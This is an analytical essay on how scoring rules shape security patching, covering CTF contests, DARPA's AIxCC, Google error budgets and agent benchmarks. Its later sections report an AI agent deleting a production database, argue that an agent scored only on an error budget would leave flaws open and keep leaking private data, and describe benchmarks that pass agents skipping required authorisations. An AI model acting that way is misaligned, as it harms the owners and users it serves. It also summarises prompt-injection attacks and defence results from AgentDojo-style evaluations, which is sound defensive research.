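On Ashlee, the side that didn't patch lost a flag but kept all its availability points. It drew with the side that patched, which lost 100 availability points. In the second Juggler match, neither attacker got in, and a defender that did nothing beat one that patched because the one that patched lost 29 points to outages.

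On average, the patched sides earned 18 fewer availability points and conceded 57 fewer flag points. But half of the flag points that unpatched sides conceded came from Jayne, the only match in which anyone captured an administrator's flag. Without that match, the patched sides earned 13 fewer availability points and conceded 17 fewer flag points, so the two effects nearly cancel. Seven matches are far too few to settle whether patching helped overall, but they suggest that a defender this clumsy had little to gain from patching against attackers this weak.

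The score also left out much of the harm an owner would care about. Attackers broke into 13 machines but captured flags on only six. According to the logs, attackers extracted passwords and read databases without capturing a flag, and none of this changed the score.

Patches weren't the only cause of downtime. On two machines, Earl and Anglicus, neither side patched anything, but all four teams lost availability points, and one team ended with none.

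### The price of a patch in CAIBench

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* uses similar matches but publishes the points for each round. A checker tests every service once a minute for 20 minutes. A healthy service earns 13 points and a failed one loses 5, so each failed round leaves the defender 18 points worse off than a healthy one. The attacker gains 100 points for a user's flag and 200 for an administrator's. In a two-team match, giving the rival 100 points hurts a team's chances as much as losing 100.

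In CAIBench, the penalty for a round of downtime is less than a fifth of the penalty for losing the user's flag. A patch that takes a service down for one round is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing that flag by more than 18 percentage points. If the attacker would take both flags, the patch needs to lower the chance by only 6 percentage points. In the 2016 final, by contrast, the penalty for a round of downtime was as large as the penalty for being exploited for two rounds.

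That comparison makes CAIBench look more favourable to patching than it is, because its attackers can score from each flag only once. In 2016, attackers could exploit the same vulnerability in every round. A victim exploited for 15 rounds would have lost 1,500 points, so a clean patch was worth making if the chance of such an attack was above about 13%. That threshold is between the 18% and 6% thresholds in CAIBench.

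Fixed flags also remove most of the incentive to repair a service after a theft. Once an attacker holds both flags, a patch can improve the defender's score only by preventing further disruption. In a real intrusion, a patch could also stop the attacker from reading new data.

The scoring at least deters defenders from switching everything off. A defender loses 360 points if a service is down for all 20 rounds, while an attacker can gain at most 300 from that service's flags. The defender loses as many points for a service that only partly works as for one that is unreachable.

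The published CAIBench matches tested alias1 on ten machines. Alias1 is made by Alias Robotics, the company behind the benchmark. It tied with GPT-5 on four machines and with Claude Sonnet 4 on five. Services often became partly or wholly unavailable even though attackers had little success, so the defenders probably caused many of the failures themselves. CAIBench also shows a defender its score during a match, so it could notice when a patch lost points. But the results don't include the number of patches, so the defender may have fixed a healthy service or left it alone.

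### Patch scoring without a live service

DARPA removed the downtime penalty in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven autonomous systems searched real open-source code for flaws, most of which the organisers had planted, and submitted patches for scoring. The systems didn't run any services, so there was no uptime to measure.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives a successful patch

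$$6 \times \left(0.5 + \frac{\text{time remaining}}{2 \times \text{total time}}\right)$$

points. An immediate patch was therefore worth 6 points and a last-minute one 3. To succeed, a patch had to pass the functional tests and stop every known attack on the flaw, including attacks that rival teams had found. A system also earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, and more for correctly linking the proof to its patch.

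DARPA then multiplied the total for each piece of software by

$$1-(1-r)^4,$$

where $r$ is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the system lost almost nothing, at 50% it lost about 6% of its points, and at 40% about 13%.

| What the system did | Points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a successful patch | 3 to 6 | Raised it |
| Submitted a patch that failed a functional test | 0 | None |
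| Submitted a patch that didn't build or fixed nothing | 0 | Lowered it |
| Submitted a redundant patch | 0 | Lowered it |
| Submitted no patch | 0 | None |

An unchanged program earned 200 points in a round of the 2016 final with no successful attacks. In 2025 an unchanged program earned nothing, so no system could gain points by leaving a known flaw unpatched to protect its uptime.

A patch that broke the program didn't lower the score either. DARPA explains that developers normally revise a patch when automatic tests reject it, and that a system might not be able to run those tests itself. This rule is reasonable when a maintainer will check the patch before release, but it would be a bad one for an autonomous defender that installs its own patches, since an outage might be the first sign that a patch is broken.

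Slowdown caused by a patch did not affect the score, although the organisers considered giving separate recognition to patches that barely affected performance. They also banned patches that merely hid a crash from the detector, which addressed a loophole in the 2015 qualifier. Enforcing the ban required reviews after the contest, because such patches can pass every automatic test.

### Did the accuracy rule discourage guessing?

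The accuracy rule was meant to deter systems from submitting many speculative patches, but it penalised the first few guesses very lightly. Suppose a system has earned 12 points on one piece of software: 2 for a proof, 6 for a patch and 4 for linking them. One wrong patch would lower its accuracy to 75% and its score by only 0.05 points, while a correct patch at the last minute would add 3 points. Guessing therefore raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above about 1.5%.

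The penalty grows with repeated failures. After six wrong patches, the same system would need about a 13% chance of being right to justify a seventh. A system that had earned no points on that software would have no score to lose by guessing, but its wrong guesses would count against any points it earned there later.

Zhang and colleagues found that three of the seven finalists (Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse) built systems that would patch a suspected flaw without first proving the flaw existed. All three limited the number of these patches and delayed them to reduce the risk of a penalty. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and checked how well its other patches had done. Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's until 30 minutes before the deadline. In a 12-hour task, these delays lowered the value of a patch by about 0.2, 1.5 and 2.9 points respectively.

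The rule made teams more careful with speculative patches, but it didn't ensure accurate submissions overall. The table covers the five finalists whose patch accuracy Zhang and colleagues discuss.

| Team | Accurate patches | Points from patches | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 171.0 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 100.9 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 31.7% | 101.6 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
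| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 68.8 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 100% | 54.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |

Theori earned slightly more from patches than Trail of Bits did, even though about two thirds of its patches counted as inaccurate. The penalty cut Theori's total score by about 7%, enough to drop it from second place to third.

Most of the invalid patches from the two least accurate teams in the table came in bursts on one or two pieces of software. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was the way the systems worked, for example by generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Both teams also allowed patches without proof, but the bursts suggest that speculation wasn't the main problem. An accuracy penalty can't deter a system from making mistakes it doesn't detect.

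Shellphish, which had built Mechanical Phish for the 2016 contest, took more care. Its system tested each patched program with automatically generated inputs for five minutes and held patches back for at least an hour. Waiting an hour lowered a patch's value by only 4% to 8%, depending on the length of the task. The system's perfect accuracy may be due partly to the extra testing and partly to which flaws it happened to patch.

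Missing patches in this contest are also poor evidence of deliberate restraint. All the finalists left the same nine flaws unpatched, although a simple agent could fix them in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to crashed systems, failure to prove the flaws, and too many tasks running at once. One team earned only 14.2 points from patches because the software that submitted them had a bug.

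### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

All of these scores depend on tests to decide whether a patch works, and tests miss many faulty patches. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, working attacks on the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. They ran it inside Claude Code, a general programming tool, and separately inside a small agent specialised in patching. Automatic checks tested whether each patched program could be built, resisted the attack and passed its functional tests. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the specialised agent.

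Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without correcting the fault behind it. Others changed what the program did. A patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and a patch to an archive tool rewrote links that it should only have checked. Another patch introduced a memory leak by removing a line that freed memory. All of these programs would have counted as fully available under an availability score based on the same functional tests.

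Models have improved considerably since then, so these error rates may no longer hold. But the problem remained in mid-2026, when few of the patches that Mierczuk and colleagues tested were fully correct.

Poor patching skill can also give a defender a reason not to patch. In the earlier worked example, a patch that always worked raised the score once the chance of a breach exceeded about 1.4% per period. If 38% of patches left the hole completely open, as a pessimistic reading of the Claude Code result would suggest, that threshold would rise to about 2.2%. It would rise further if some patches also broke the service. A defender that knew its error rate would therefore leave more weaknesses unpatched to maximise its score.

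The owner's threshold would rise in the same proportion, from about 0.14% to 0.22%, so some of that extra caution would be in the owner's interest. A more skilful model would lower both thresholds and patch more often under the same scoring rule, but the tenfold gap between the defender's threshold and the owner's would remain.

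## Do error budgets hold back security work in live services?

Nobody seems to have shown that error budgets make companies patch less. There is good evidence that administrators delay patches to avoid downtime. A team that has nearly used up its error budget has some reason to postpone a patch that needs a restart, but a team with plenty left has little reason to wait and may even find the downtime easier to justify.

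Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large online services, in which software engineers handle operations. Google has published several books about this approach, and many other companies have copied it.

### How an error budget works

A service-level indicator measures how well a service is working. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends calculating it by dividing good events by total events, such as the share of web requests that succeed. A service-level objective is the target for that indicator, and the error budget is 100% minus the target. If a service has a 99.9% target and receives 3 million requests in four weeks, its budget is 3,000 failed requests. An outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget.

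Error budgets are meant to settle a dispute between product developers and reliability engineers. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, companies judge the developers largely by how fast they release new features and the engineers by how well the service stays up, so the developers want to release constantly and the engineers want to slow them down. A shared budget lets the developers release as long as some of it remains. Neither group's main measure includes break-ins, so this arrangement leaves security to others.

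An error budget also differs from the contest scores in earlier sections, because a team gains nothing by finishing far above its target. Google treats the target as both a minimum and a maximum. If a service is much more reliable than it needs to be, the team has probably been too cautious about changing it.

### How much of the budget a restart uses

Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016), in *Site Reliability Engineering*, list the downtime that each availability target allows. At 99.9%, a service can be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days, so a ten-minute restart to install a security patch uses 23% of the budget. At 99.99%, the budget is 4.3 minutes, and the same restart uses more than twice the budget.

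This assumes that the entire service stops at once. Most large services run on many servers, and engineers can restart them one at a time while the others carry the traffic. If the system stops sending requests to each server before that server restarts, users may notice nothing. If it keeps sending requests to servers that are down, restarting them one at a time doesn't reduce the number of failures. With ten servers that each take ten minutes to restart, a tenth of requests would fail for 100 minutes, which is as many failures as a full outage of ten minutes. The number of failures depends on how quickly the system redirects the traffic. If that takes 30 seconds per server, the failures add up to half a minute of full outage, however many servers there are.

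| Target | Allowed downtime in 30 days | Budget used by a ten-minute full restart | Budget used by a rolling restart (30 seconds of failures per server) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 23% | 1.2% |
| 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | 46% | 2.3% |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 231% | 12% |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 2,315% | 116% |

Rolling restarts need spare servers. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends having enough capacity to handle peak traffic with the two largest units out of action, so that one can be down for maintenance while another fails unexpectedly. A company that pays for this capacity spends more on hardware but uses much less of its error budget on patching. A small company with only one database server still uses up error budget whenever it takes that server down to patch it.

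Counting requests instead of minutes changes the result too. Google mostly counts requests, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up. A ten-minute full restart then uses 2.3% of a 99.9% budget when traffic is a tenth of the average, and 69% at a peak of three times the average. Teams therefore have a reason to restart at night, which their users would probably prefer too.

Some services have separate targets for speed, so a permanent protection can count against a service more than a restart would. In Google's worked example, a game server answers 99% of requests within 891 milliseconds, and the proposed target is 900. A security check that slowed every request by 2% would raise the figure to about 909 milliseconds, and the service would miss its target for as long as the check stayed on. The Cyber Grand Challenge final was more lenient, allowing 5% overhead without a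 penalty.

A company can also decide that planned maintenance doesn't count as downtime. Google once did this for the website where advertisers manage their campaigns, because most advertisers work during business hours. But Google (2011) stopped exempting planned maintenance in the service agreement for its Apps customers, and began counting previously ignored interruptions of less than ten minutes. After these changes, even a nine-minute security restart would lower the measured uptime.

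### What happens when the budget runs out

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), Google's published example for an imaginary game service, exempts security fixes from its release freeze. A team that has overspent its four-week budget will "halt all changes and releases other than P0 issues or security fixes" until the service is back within its target. P0 is Google's label for the most urgent bugs.

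Google's earlier wording, in its collection of best practices, was narrower. It made an exception for "urgent security and bug fixes addressing any cause of the increased errors". This could mean that a security fix qualifies only if the flaw is also causing errors, which few flaws do before somebody exploits them. The 2018 version removes this ambiguity and drops the word "urgent".

Neither version clearly covers hardening in the broad sense. A patch for a known flaw is a security fix, but a team might have to argue that a precautionary library upgrade, a new check or a reduction in the service's permissions is one too. A freeze on routine upgrades can also make later security fixes harder. In *Design for a Changing Landscape*, Kaczorowski, Lunney and colleagues advise teams to keep third-party software up to date so that they can apply a critical patch without first working through a backlog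 of other changes. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep working during a freeze, unreleased changes build up and the releases that follow almost inevitably break.

The exemption lets a team install a security fix during a freeze, but requests that fail while the service restarts still count against the budget. Thurgood's policy excuses a team from extra reliability work if penetration testers, who attack a service with its owner's permission, used up the budget. It has no similar clause for downtime caused by a security fix.

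Suppose a service with a 43.2-minute budget has been down for 35 minutes, and 20 of those minutes came from an outage that will drop out of the 30-day window in six days. A ten-minute security restart today would bring the total to 45 minutes and freeze feature releases for six days. If the team waits until the old outage drops out, the same restart would bring the total to only 25 minutes. The exemption applies on both dates, but the team can avoid the freeze by leaving the flaw open for six more days.

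The incentive to wait disappears when the service is far from its limit. If the service had been down for only 10 minutes, the restart would bring the total to 20 minutes and have no immediate consequence. Every minute of downtime lost points in the contests, but under an error budget most minutes have no consequence and a few have serious consequences.

Thurgood's policy sets a second threshold for any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget. The team must then write a postmortem (a review of what went wrong) and take on at least one top-priority task to fix the cause. With a 99.9% availability target, 20% of the budget is about eight minutes of full outage. A ten-minute security restart would exceed that, although a sensible team probably wouldn't treat planned work as an incident.

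### What happens when budget is left over

An unspent error budget can encourage maintenance. Google says developers can take more risks when the budget is large, and it advises teams with a reliable service and happy customers to consider relaxing the release process and making changes faster. A team that has used five minutes of a 99.9% monthly budget could make three ten-minute security restarts and still have eight minutes left for accidents.

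Whether an error budget discourages patching therefore depends on what it replaced. Google describes companies with no formal target and "an unspoken goal of 100% uptime". In such a company, any restart is a failure somebody has to explain. Google argues against a 100% target partly because such a target would make updates impossible, and it lists security patches among the changes that cause outages. A company that moves from that unspoken goal to a 99.9% target gives its administrators permission to patch.

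Patches still have to compete with new features for the same minutes of allowed downtime. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an excerpt from Google's first book on the subject, says that a team can spend its budget on anything, but ideally would spend all of it on the risks of launching quickly. A product manager who has planned two risky launches this month may not want to give up a quarter of the budget for a restart.

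The choice of window also matters. If the budget resets on the first of each month, a team with 15 unused minutes on the last day can use them to patch that evening without reducing the next month's budget. Google generally recommends a rolling four-week window, because users don't forget an outage when the month changes. With a rolling window, downtime on any date counts against the budget for four weeks, so a team can't avoid this by patching just before a reset.

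An unspent budget can also allow carelessness. In *Embracing Risk*, developers who want to skimp on testing may do so if enough budget remains. But spare downtime isn't a good reason to skip the tests on a security patch, because a bad patch can leak data or leave the flaw open without making any requests fail.

### What the budget doesn't count

A breach may use none of the error budget. In Google's example, a request fails only if the server returns a server error code (in the 500s). An attacker who downloads customer records receives an ordinary success code, so measured availability can stay at 100% throughout the theft. In the patching formula, the scored loss is zero unless the attacker also disrupts the service.

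Google's engineers have goals besides uptime. *Embracing Risk* describes an address book that shows one user's private contacts to another, and concludes that engineers should take the whole service down while they fix the problem. With a 99.9% availability target, a two-hour shutdown would use 278% of a 30-day error budget, while leaving the service up might use none.

Under the same counting rule, some defences use none of the error budget. A server that refuses a suspicious request usually returns a "forbidden" code in the 400s, which counts as a success in Google's example. Wrongly blocking a paying customer counts as a success too, so the rule would also fail to penalise a defender that blocked far too much.

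Budget percentages can make downtime look more serious than it is. Google's example of how to value reliability is a service with $1 million in revenue, for which raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900. If that is a year's revenue, ten minutes of downtime loses about $19. A ten-minute security restart would still use 23% of the month's budget at 99.9%, and a manager who hears that percentage may well overestimate the harm.

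### Do administrators delay patches to avoid downtime?

Error budgets do hold back security work, but other causes of delay are more common. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake et al., 2022) follows eight teams at two organisations that patch healthcare systems. Of the 232 tasks completed between 2016 and 2021, 132 were late. Restrictions on service availability made up 6% of the 417 reasons identified for the delays, while poor coordination, the largest group, made up 24.9%.

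The 6% is an underestimate, because the coordination group included waiting for hospitals to approve the downtime. Problems inside the two organisations were more common than problems with outsiders, so those approvals can account for at most half of that group. Roughly 6% to 18% of the reasons therefore involved concern about downtime, or somewhat more if we include change freezes and patches that staff abandoned halfway to avoid disruption.

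Some of this caution was justified. One participant said staff always phone the ambulance service before patching, even with approval, in case the restart would interrupt an operation. Other delays occurred because some patches needed several restarts, which didn't fit in the usual four-hour window.

The study also describes a 2019 change freeze, from 15 November to 3 December, that pushed November's Microsoft security patches into the first week of December. Moving patches off the standard schedule took one team 15 to 20 hours of work a month. The freeze was set by the calendar rather than an error budget, but it shows that a freeze without a working exemption for security can delay patches.

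Administrators elsewhere report the same worry. In *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources*, Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues (2020) surveyed 67 administrators, of whom 59 (88%) had found downtime an obstacle to installing updates, though some only rarely. Only 24 (36%) chose one of the two most frequent points on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". Nearly all respondents agreed that prompt security updates are important.

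The most striking evidence comes from one administrator whom Tiefenau and colleagues interviewed. When his company moved from a version of the Solaris operating system that needed long downtime for upgrades to one that needed almost none, it went from three updates a year to one a week. The newer version also made bad updates easy to undo, so less downtime may not explain the whole change. Still, a seventeenfold increase suggests that downtime had been more than a minor concern.

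Organisations have recently taken longer to fix security flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches. Across 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports Verizon's explanation that organisations often have too many flaws and too little time, which has more to do with workload than with uptime targets.

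*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) uses the same data to argue that organisations struggle with checking what a patch might break, scheduling its release and getting customers to upgrade, rather than with writing it. If that is right, AI systems that write patches quickly won't shorten the delay much, because most of it comes after the patch is written. Fear of downtime would affect those later steps, but the data don't separate it from other causes of delay.

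None of this research measured error budgets. Any company that records its patch dates and its remaining budget could compare the two to find out whether budgets hold back patches. If they do, patches should bunch just after an old outage drops out of the budget's rolling window. Services that can't restart without downtime should also patch later under a 99.99% target than under a 99.9% one. Without that comparison, the case against error budgets rests on their arithmetic and on evidence about downtime in general.

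### Defences that people reject because they are slow

Kaczorowski and colleagues write that a company may never be able to apply a particular patch because the slowdown would violate its performance requirements. In that case, they advise restricting access to the vulnerable part instead. In the survey by Tiefenau and colleagues, 43 of the 67 administrators (64%) had found performance an obstacle to updating, though only nine encountered it often.

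In late 2018, Linux developers turned on a new protection against one variant of Spectre, a family of processor flaws that can let one program read another's secrets. The protection applied to every program, and some workloads slowed by as much as half. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, objected that it wasn't worth the slowdown for most users. The developers then restricted it by default to programs that request it or run in certain sandboxes.

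I don't think this was neglect, because few programs handle secrets while sharing a processor with hostile code, and those that do could still get the protection. But the slowdown was much easier to measure than the attacks prevented, as is also true of an autonomous defender's patches.

### When a security update causes the outage

The strongest argument for caution is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack, and that day it sent customers a faulty file of detection data that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally and staff had to repair them by hand. A computer that stayed down for 24 hours had as much downtime as a 99.9% availability target allows in 33 months.

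*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025), a review of why organisations do and don't patch, cites the outage as a reason to fear the side effects of patches. The file was closer to the firewall adjustment behind the Cloudflare outage of December 2025 than to a patch in the strict sense, since it didn't repair a flaw. Both the file and the firewall adjustment were protective changes that reached a whole network almost at once.

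But delaying security work has caused outages on a similar scale. Nurse also recalls the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, when at least 45 British hospital groups couldn't use their computer systems and had to cancel appointments and operations. Government auditors found that basic security practice, including patching, could have prevented the attack or reduced its effects. A hospital that avoids a restart to protect its uptime may have a much longer outage later.

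Releasing updates in stages reduces the danger of rushing them. Suppose a bad update makes every server that receives it fail for an hour before engineers notice. Releasing it to the whole service at once would use 139% of a 99.9% error budget, while releasing it first to servers with 1% of the traffic would use 1.4%. A team with an error budget therefore has a good reason to release in stages. An error budget might not have given CrowdStrike that reason, because the machines that crashed belonged to customers and wouldn't have counted against a budget for CrowdStrike's own servers.

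However, the other 99% of servers stay exposed during the first stage. Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn in *Design for Recovery* that the alternative, releasing quickly and undoing any bad patch, can bring the original flaw back.

Kaczorowski and colleagues think that even an urgent patch should go out gradually, over hours or days. Their example is Shellshock, a flaw in a widely used command-line program. The flaw became public in September 2014, and attackers began exploiting it the same day. Google still tested the patch on its standard servers, then installed it on them much faster than usual by skipping the long phases of a normal release. It dealt separately with a few unusual machines that needed manual work. Joyner and colleagues recommend using the normal release system for emergencies and raising its speed limit, so that engineers don't rely on a rarely used tool when they are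 under the most pressure.

### AI agents that run live services

Some companies now let AI agents operate live systems, but published examples of agents with their own reliability targets are hard to find. Existing work mostly applies Google's methods to the agents' own reliability. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working agent system, describes deliberately breaking rules to test whether the automatic checks detect it. The researchers adopted this practice after finding that 67 checks had been running empty text instead of real tests for months. An agent judging its own performance by those checks would have seen a perfect record.

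Agents have damaged live systems. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that an AI agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, writes that three months of customer data disappeared. Crane blamed Cursor (the programming tool he was using) and Anthropic's Claude Opus model, among others, while many online commenters blamed Crane. The agent was there to write code rather than to keep a service running, and there is no sign that an uptime target led to the deletion.

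The incident also shows that an availability figure might barely reflect data loss. If a service keeps answering requests after it loses its data, even with empty results, those answers can count as successes. Google recommends measuring stored data separately, by the proportion of records that users can still read.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in a high count. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of agents in use. The usual response has been to restrict agents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), for example, covers how companies can limit agents' autonomy and recover from their mistakes.

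If a company did give an agent an error budget as its only objective, the agent would behave differently from a human team under the same budget. People who run a service also worry about breaches, their customers and their jobs, so they may patch even when it means a freeze. The agent would have no reason to patch unless it expected an attack to cause downtime. It would be indifferent to a harmless restart while it had minutes of downtime left in its budget, but near the limit it would do better to leave the flaw open. If the service began showing users' private contacts to strangers, the agent would do better to keep it running, although Google's engineers would shut it down.

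## Do agent benchmarks count safety checks as wasted effort?

Many agent benchmarks in effect count safety checks as wasted effort. A safety check is a step that guards against harm rather than advancing the task, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a file. The check uses up part of a step limit or worsens the agent's place in a cost ranking, and a test of the finished task gives no credit for the harm it prevented. Some newer benchmarks instead fail an agent that skips a required check.

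Checks don't always lose points under the ordinary rules, because an agent that rereads its work may catch a mistake that would have failed the task. The checks that lose points are mostly those that prevent harm the benchmark doesn't measure, much as a patch in the Cyber Grand Challenge lost points when nobody attacked. Developers who want a high score have a reason to remove these checks, whether or not the agents respond to the score.

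### Step limits

Benchmarks for agents that operate a computer often limit the number of steps, where a step is one round of looking at the screen and acting. Suppose a task has a limit of 15 steps and can be solved in 12. An agent that makes no checks passes with three steps to spare. A more careful agent asks for confirmation before deleting a folder and before sending an email, and twice verifies that a change worked. These four checks bring its total to 16 steps, so the run ends before it finishes and the task counts as failed, although it would have passed with three checks.

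Now suppose that an agent without checks deletes the wrong folder in 5% of runs, and that the four checks would always prevent this. The agent without checks passes 95% of runs if the benchmark detects the deletion, and all of them if it doesn't. The agent with checks passes no runs with a limit of 15 and all runs with a limit of 16.

Real limits are looser. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, contains 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several websites, and tested agents with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. If checks lengthened every task by a third, as in the example, these limits would cut off tasks that need more than about 112, 225 and 375 steps respectively without checks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps when it took one action per step, so even the largest limit would probably have affected some of its tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps and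 completed about 14% of tasks whichever limit applied, so it had plenty of room for checks.

An agent can also save steps by combining actions. Claude Opus 4.8 fitted an average of 482 actions into 103 steps, so it could often verify a change in the same step as other work. It is harder to combine a request for confirmation with other work, because the agent has to wait for the answer before it acts.

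Developers can also soften a step limit. In *Surfer 2* (2025), an agent that reached 100 steps on the original OSWorld lost its memory of the run but could continue from where it was. The developers also set a minimum of 15 steps to stop it from finishing too early.

Some benchmarks measure efficiency directly. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) supplies the best human route for each of the 369 original OSWorld tasks and compares agents' steps with it. If the human route has no confirmation step, an agent that asks for confirmation looks less efficient. *OSWorld-Human* also identifies planning, reflection and judging as the main sources of delay, and an agent that checks its work has to do more of all three.

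### Cost rankings

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that comparisons between agents must control for cost, since an agent can often raise its accuracy by using more computation. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists each agent's accuracy next to its cost and marks those with the best accuracy for their cost level. Suppose two agents both complete 60% of tasks, one for $1.00 per task and the other for $1.20 because it runs extra safety checks. The leaderboard would not mark the second agent unless its checks also raised its accuracy, for example to 61%.

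A difference that small is often due to chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) reanalysed 58,197 records from this leaderboard and compared neighbouring agents on the line of best accuracy for each cost. Of the 35 differences in accuracy between neighbours, 27 were statistically unresolved. An agent with costly checks could therefore gain or lose its mark by luck, while the extra cost would show up every time.

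Verification made up 9.8% of agents' activity on *OSWorld 2.0*. If it used money and output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) in the same proportion, it accounted for about $3.50 of the $35.80 that Claude Opus 4.7 cost per task, and about 15,000 of its 150,000 output tokens.

An agent that stopped verifying would appear to use about a tenth less effort, but it would probably also complete fewer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* lists skipped verification among the main reasons for failure. The completion score therefore already gives agents a reason to do more of this kind of check.

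### Stopping to ask

*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 earlier benchmarks for command-line agents. Several had no user taking part during the task, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. In such a benchmark, an agent that asks for permission gets no useful answer, so the request uses up effort and may leave the task unfinished.

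AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, judges most tasks by the state of the user's accounts and files at the end, so an agent that asks about a payment instead of making it fails. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 often put off payments when the request left out details, and therefore told the model that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. That was a sensible way to test the paper's defence against attacks, but it removed a precaution that many users would want before an agent sends money.

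Even when a benchmark simulates a user, asking the user a question may not help. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users with different personalities give agents tasks, sometimes leaving out requirements. Within the same task, four models scored higher in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five scored lower. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

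The simulated users were partly to blame. About 9% of their answers contradicted the task, and runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Real users would sometimes give wrong answers too, but they can usually correct them after seeing the result.

### When only the result counts

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) points out that SWE-bench and similar tests don't check whether code is secure. An agent passes if it adds a feature that works but lets strangers read the database. Time spent fixing the flaw can't raise the score, and the score may fall if the fix breaks a feature.

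*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) measured this trade-off with Claude Code, which received instructions either to check that its code worked or to write code that was both functional and secure.

| Instructions | Code works | Code is secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check function | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Function and security | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |

A benchmark that tests only function would score the first version 5.4 points higher, while one that requires both function and security would score the second 1.2 points higher. The percentages are consistent with 48 tasks attempted five times each, so the second version's lead is about three attempts out of 240 and could easily be chance. The larger gaps in the first two columns are better evidence that the request for security made code safer but broke some features.

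The same problem affects customer service benchmarks. τ-bench gives agents an airline's or a shop's rules, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the benchmark judges success by the final state of the database. An agent that skips a required authorisation can therefore pass if it makes the right booking. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reviewed the full conversations of three models and concluded that 27% to 78% of their successes included a violation. Excluding these successes changed the models' ranking.

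These percentages cover more than safety, because Cao and colleagues also disqualified runs in which the agent misreported data or left a question unanswered. GPT-5 did most of the judging, although it was one of the three models under test. The researchers checked 131 cases by hand and found that the benchmark had faults, such as contradictory scoring. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but τ-bench's score clearly doesn't distinguish an authorised booking from an unauthorised one.

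*OSWorld 2.0* checks for some harmful side effects but reports them separately from the completion score. One agent successfully uploaded a project but also published a secret key from one of its files. Another saw that the disk had about 398 MB left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. Scanning the project for keys or freeing up space first would have used extra steps without raising the completion score.

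### How AgentDojo measures a defence

AgentDojo's main purpose is to test resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an agent reads. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, defined three measures:

- success without attack, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes;
- success under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
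- attack rate, the share of attacked cases in which it does what the attacker wanted.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark with adaptive attacks. A language model rewrites each malicious message up to six times, and its only feedback is whether earlier versions worked. The table shows results for GPT-5.4-mini against these attacks, with no defence and with six of the ten defences tested in the paper.

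| Defence | How it works | Success without attack | Success under attack | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 84.2% | 61.4% | 5.1% |
| Reminder | Repeats the user's request | 80.7% | 64.3% | 2.1% |
| None | | 77.2% | 62.2% | 8.7% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent can use | 73.7% | 58.4% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive values came from | 66.7% | 57.8% | 1.8% |
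| CaMeL | Plans the task before reading outside data | 52.6% | 42.2% | 1.8% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 47.4% | 40.1% | 5.1% |

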